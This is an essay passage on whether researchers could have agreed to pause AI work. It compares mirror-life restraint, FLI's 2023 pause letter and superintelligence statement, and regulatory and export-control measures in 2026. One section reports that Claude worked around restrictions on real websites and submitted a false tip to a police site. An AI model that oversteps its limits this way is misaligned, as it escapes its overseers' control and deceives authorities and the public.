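One of the entreaties made a specific request about mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. According to Think Global Health, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policy-makers joined its authors in declaring that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks." Even if all of them had attended the summit, they would have been only about a third of the participants. Under FLI's 2017 rule, the text would have needed about 270 votes.

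The entreaty might have won more support in a formal ballot, because not signing a text is different from voting against it. It still shows how a low threshold can let a firm proposal through, but a text with 10% support has much less authority than one that nearly everyone accepts.

### Holding back from mirror life

Mirror life counts against the idea that AI's immaturity was enough to rule out restraint. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which they thought were at least a decade away. Some of these scientists had spent years working towards creating such bacteria.

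They argued that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, much as a left hand does not fit a right-handed glove. The viruses and amoebae that keep natural bacteria in check might not be able to attack them either. The bacteria could then spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and perhaps plants. Scientists could design them to depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but someone with moderate training could probably remove that safeguard.

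Members of the group wrote in *Think Global Health* that, as far as they knew, everyone who had been trying to create mirror bacteria had stopped. They advocate this restraint, so they have reason to present it as a success, but they admit that scientists' self-restraint is not enough. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a biosecurity expert, Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who was disappointed that there had been no immediate moratorium. A UNESCO ethics committee had recommended a global one.

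Still, the scientists gave up a goal long before they could reach it, because of a danger nobody had observed. This adds to the evidence that AI's immaturity was not what kept researchers from promising in 2017 to stop later.

But mirror life was much easier to give up. Its opponents could identify it by its chemistry, and could leave most related research alone because individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce. They had trouble deciding where work on molecules should stop, but they agreed on the endpoint they wanted to avoid. AI researchers had no comparable test for superintelligence.

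Only a few scientists had wanted to make mirror bacteria, and they expected modest benefits, whereas OpenAI and DeepMind already existed to build very powerful AI. Biologists might have found mirror life harder to give up if several large companies had been racing to build it.

### The 2023 call for a pause

AI itself provides a better test, because the field became far more capable within a few years. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a letter calling for a pause, which the Asilomar participants had not done in 2017. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the main developers. If the laboratories did not act quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium.

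FLI justified the letter by quoting its own Importance principle and complaining that the planning the principle called for was not happening. Because the list of principles had not led to enough care, FLI now asked for a halt.

By 2023 the Future of Life Institute could describe the work it wanted to stop. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggests a limit on the total computation used in training, which most researchers considered a good guide to a system's power. The request applied to "a very small pool of actors." Large training runs were also hard to hide. Tegmark told Albergotti that only a few companies made the necessary chips, and that the computing centres used so much electricity that people could detect them from space.

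FLI also cited the biologists' 1975 meeting as a precedent. The two letters had similar origins. FLI's staff wrote theirs in consultation with a few experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and then asked others to sign, so they did not need 90% of a conference to agree.

But Berg had got the signatures of Cohen and Boyer, whose own research was at stake. FLI's letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures, yet Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of the leading AI laboratories, all refused to sign.

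Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* reported that developers' work was "still charging ahead," although the letter had helped make it normal to express fear of AI. Reid Hoffman, who had been at the 2017 meeting, told Axios that the letter's authors had damaged their credibility with AI developers. People who wanted to keep those developers' goodwill in 2017 had worried about this loss of credibility.

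### Why Hassabis refused to sign

Hassabis told the journalist Sebastian Mallaby that he refused because he thought only the people who signed would stop, and that a pause would be useless unless the whole world, including China, joined in. He also asked who would have monitored it (Mallaby, *The Infinity Machine*, 2026).

Hassabis also argued that a pause could make things worse. During a ten-year moratorium on AI research, companies would keep building better chips and data centres. When it ended, a talented teenager might have as much computing power at home as a data centre had before the moratorium. He preferred the existing race, which had only a few leading developers who all knew each other.

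His worry about hardware is reasonable for a ten-year pause, but FLI had asked for six months, in which chips would improve much less. The small number of developers is at least as good an argument for a pause as against one, since a few people who know each other are more likely to agree to stop.

He also objected that nobody could make outsiders join and that nobody would check whether those who joined complied. He did not tell Mallaby that training runs were too vague a target, or that AI was harmless. Two months after the letter, he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

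The failure of the 2023 letter is good evidence that immaturity was not the only obstacle. By then, a proposal existed, laboratories could have measured the work in question, and thousands of people wanted to stop it. But the main developers had not agreed to a pause, and there was no way to hold them to one.

AI had also become much more valuable by the time of the later refusals. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025 (Digital Watch, *The Day After AGI*, 2026). Companies had less to lose in 2017 from a pause on their most advanced research, so the later refusals do not prove that the same people would have refused then.

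Progress in AI may therefore have both helped and hindered the case for a pause, by making the research easier to define but harder to give up. Cobb draws a similar lesson from biotechnology. He thinks people should debate a technology before it is commercialized, and that it is already too late to do much about AI until its harms become overwhelming. The laws and orders of 2026 suggest that this is too gloomy, but his point about timing fits the 2023 letter well.

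### A call to prohibit superintelligence

In the autumn of 2025 FLI tried again with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely. FLI's website lists 134,015 signatures.

FLI's deferral applied to a machine that nobody had built, but its two conditions closely resemble those of the gene-editing summit ten years earlier, which also asked that the safety problems be solved and that society broadly agree.

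FLI could have written nearly the same sentence in 2017, since this wording doesn't depend on GPT-4 or any other system. Instead it published the weaker principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. A company can easily claim to meet that test, but it would have much more trouble claiming that most scientists agreed its plan was safe.

The 90% rule and the participants' own ambitions therefore explain the lack of such a statement in 2017 better than AI's immaturity does. But the statement leaves the hardest technical question open, because a laboratory would still need to know which experiments counted as developing superintelligence. It was also an appeal to the public and to governments, so researchers who sign it are asking for a law rather than agreeing among themselves to stop.

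### What laboratory leaders wanted in 2026

Hassabis sounded more open to a pause in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would support one if every other major AI company were willing to stop developing bigger models so that regulation and society could catch up. He answered "I think so," according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the exchange.

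He may not have changed his mind, because Chang's question removed his main objection of 2023 by assuming that everyone else would join. His worry about improving hardware would still apply in her scenario, so coordination had probably always mattered more to him.

At Davos that week, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination "that is hard." Amodei expected AI as capable as a Nobel laureate in many fields within a year or two and wished it would take five to ten. He said his company could not just slow down, because rival countries were building the same technology and an agreement with them would be very difficult to enforce. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he argued, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work something out.

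That confidence is hard to test. The two men ran competing companies, and they would also have had to persuade other American developers. But both saw getting rivals to comply as the main difficulty, rather than deciding what to stop.

In May, Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that he wanted "smart, targeted" regulation with regular independent tests of AI models, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026). In July he proposed a new standards body. Axios reports that he based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private watchdog funded by the American financial industry and overseen by a government agency. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Semafor explains that if the body found a serious danger, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

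His plan develops what he suggested on the 2017 panel and adds a public authority. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that later that month employees also asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI down. This may be the closest AI researchers have come to the 1974 letter's request for NIH guidelines, although Berg's committee also stopped some work while it waited for an answer.

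In September Amodei publicly urged AI developers to coordinate a slowdown. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that Musk and Altman supported him, and that Hassabis said the "direction is correct" although the details needed work. All four men had attended the 2017 meeting. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) lists competition, the US government's reluctance and international rivalry among the obstacles. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that agreeing on a slowdown could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

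These statements support the view that AI lacked a way to hold its developers to an agreement. By 2026 the systems were powerful and the leaders said they would like to slow down, but they were still looking for someone to organise a slowdown. The statements are weaker evidence of what the leaders would do, because a chief executive who promises to stop if everyone else stops gives up nothing until the others agree, and can meanwhile gain a reputation for caution.

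### Limits that took effect in 2026

One developer, Anthropic, did suspend a practice on its own. In October 2026, it disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, one version submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as *Fortune* reported. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

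Governments imposed the binding duties. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) covers the laws of New York and California, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) covers the European Union's AI Act. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June.

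| Measure | Who imposed it | What it does | Research it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension, October 2026 | Anthropic | Ends live internet access in internal evaluations | Tests that need a live connection |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | California | Requires published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports within 15 days | None |
| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | New York | Requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
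| AI Act powers, since August 2026 | European Union | Let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers | None directly |
| Export-control order, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June to 1 July | None directly |

Anthropic's suspension is a narrow deferral, like Berg's decision in the early 1970s to postpone part of his own experiment, and it fits the immaturity explanation. In 2017 nobody had a general-purpose AI system that could access a police website and cause trouble, so nobody had any reason to keep one offline. Once such systems existed, a developer could identify a risky kind of test and stop running it.

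But the suspension also required little sacrifice, because Anthropic could go on training models and testing them offline, and it did not need its rivals to join the suspension. It acted after its models had misbehaved, whereas Berg's committee had acted before any known accident. A company's willingness to take a small step after an incident is weak evidence that it would give up a major line of research to prevent one.

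The state laws provide some of the outside scrutiny that a pause in 2017 would have lacked. California now protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report serious incidents. In 2018, the state's legislature had only expressed support for FLI's principles.

New York's lawmakers also wrote a rule without first defining a dangerous experiment, by placing safety duties on large AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also keep a model off the market, which might be the heavier penalty.

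The June order was the most forceful of these measures. The Commerce Department made Anthropic, a leading developer, withdraw its best models for 19 days without waiting for its competitors to agree. This supports the view that AI needed a public authority more than it needed better-behaved researchers. The order is an imperfect precedent for a research pause, though, because it took finished models away from users but did not forbid Anthropic to develop new ones. Export controls are also a tool of national security and trade, so the order is not simply an AI version of the NIH's safety rules.

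Government action also depended on how advanced AI was. Officials in 2017 had the same general power to control exports, but little reason to order a program like AlphaGo withdrawn.
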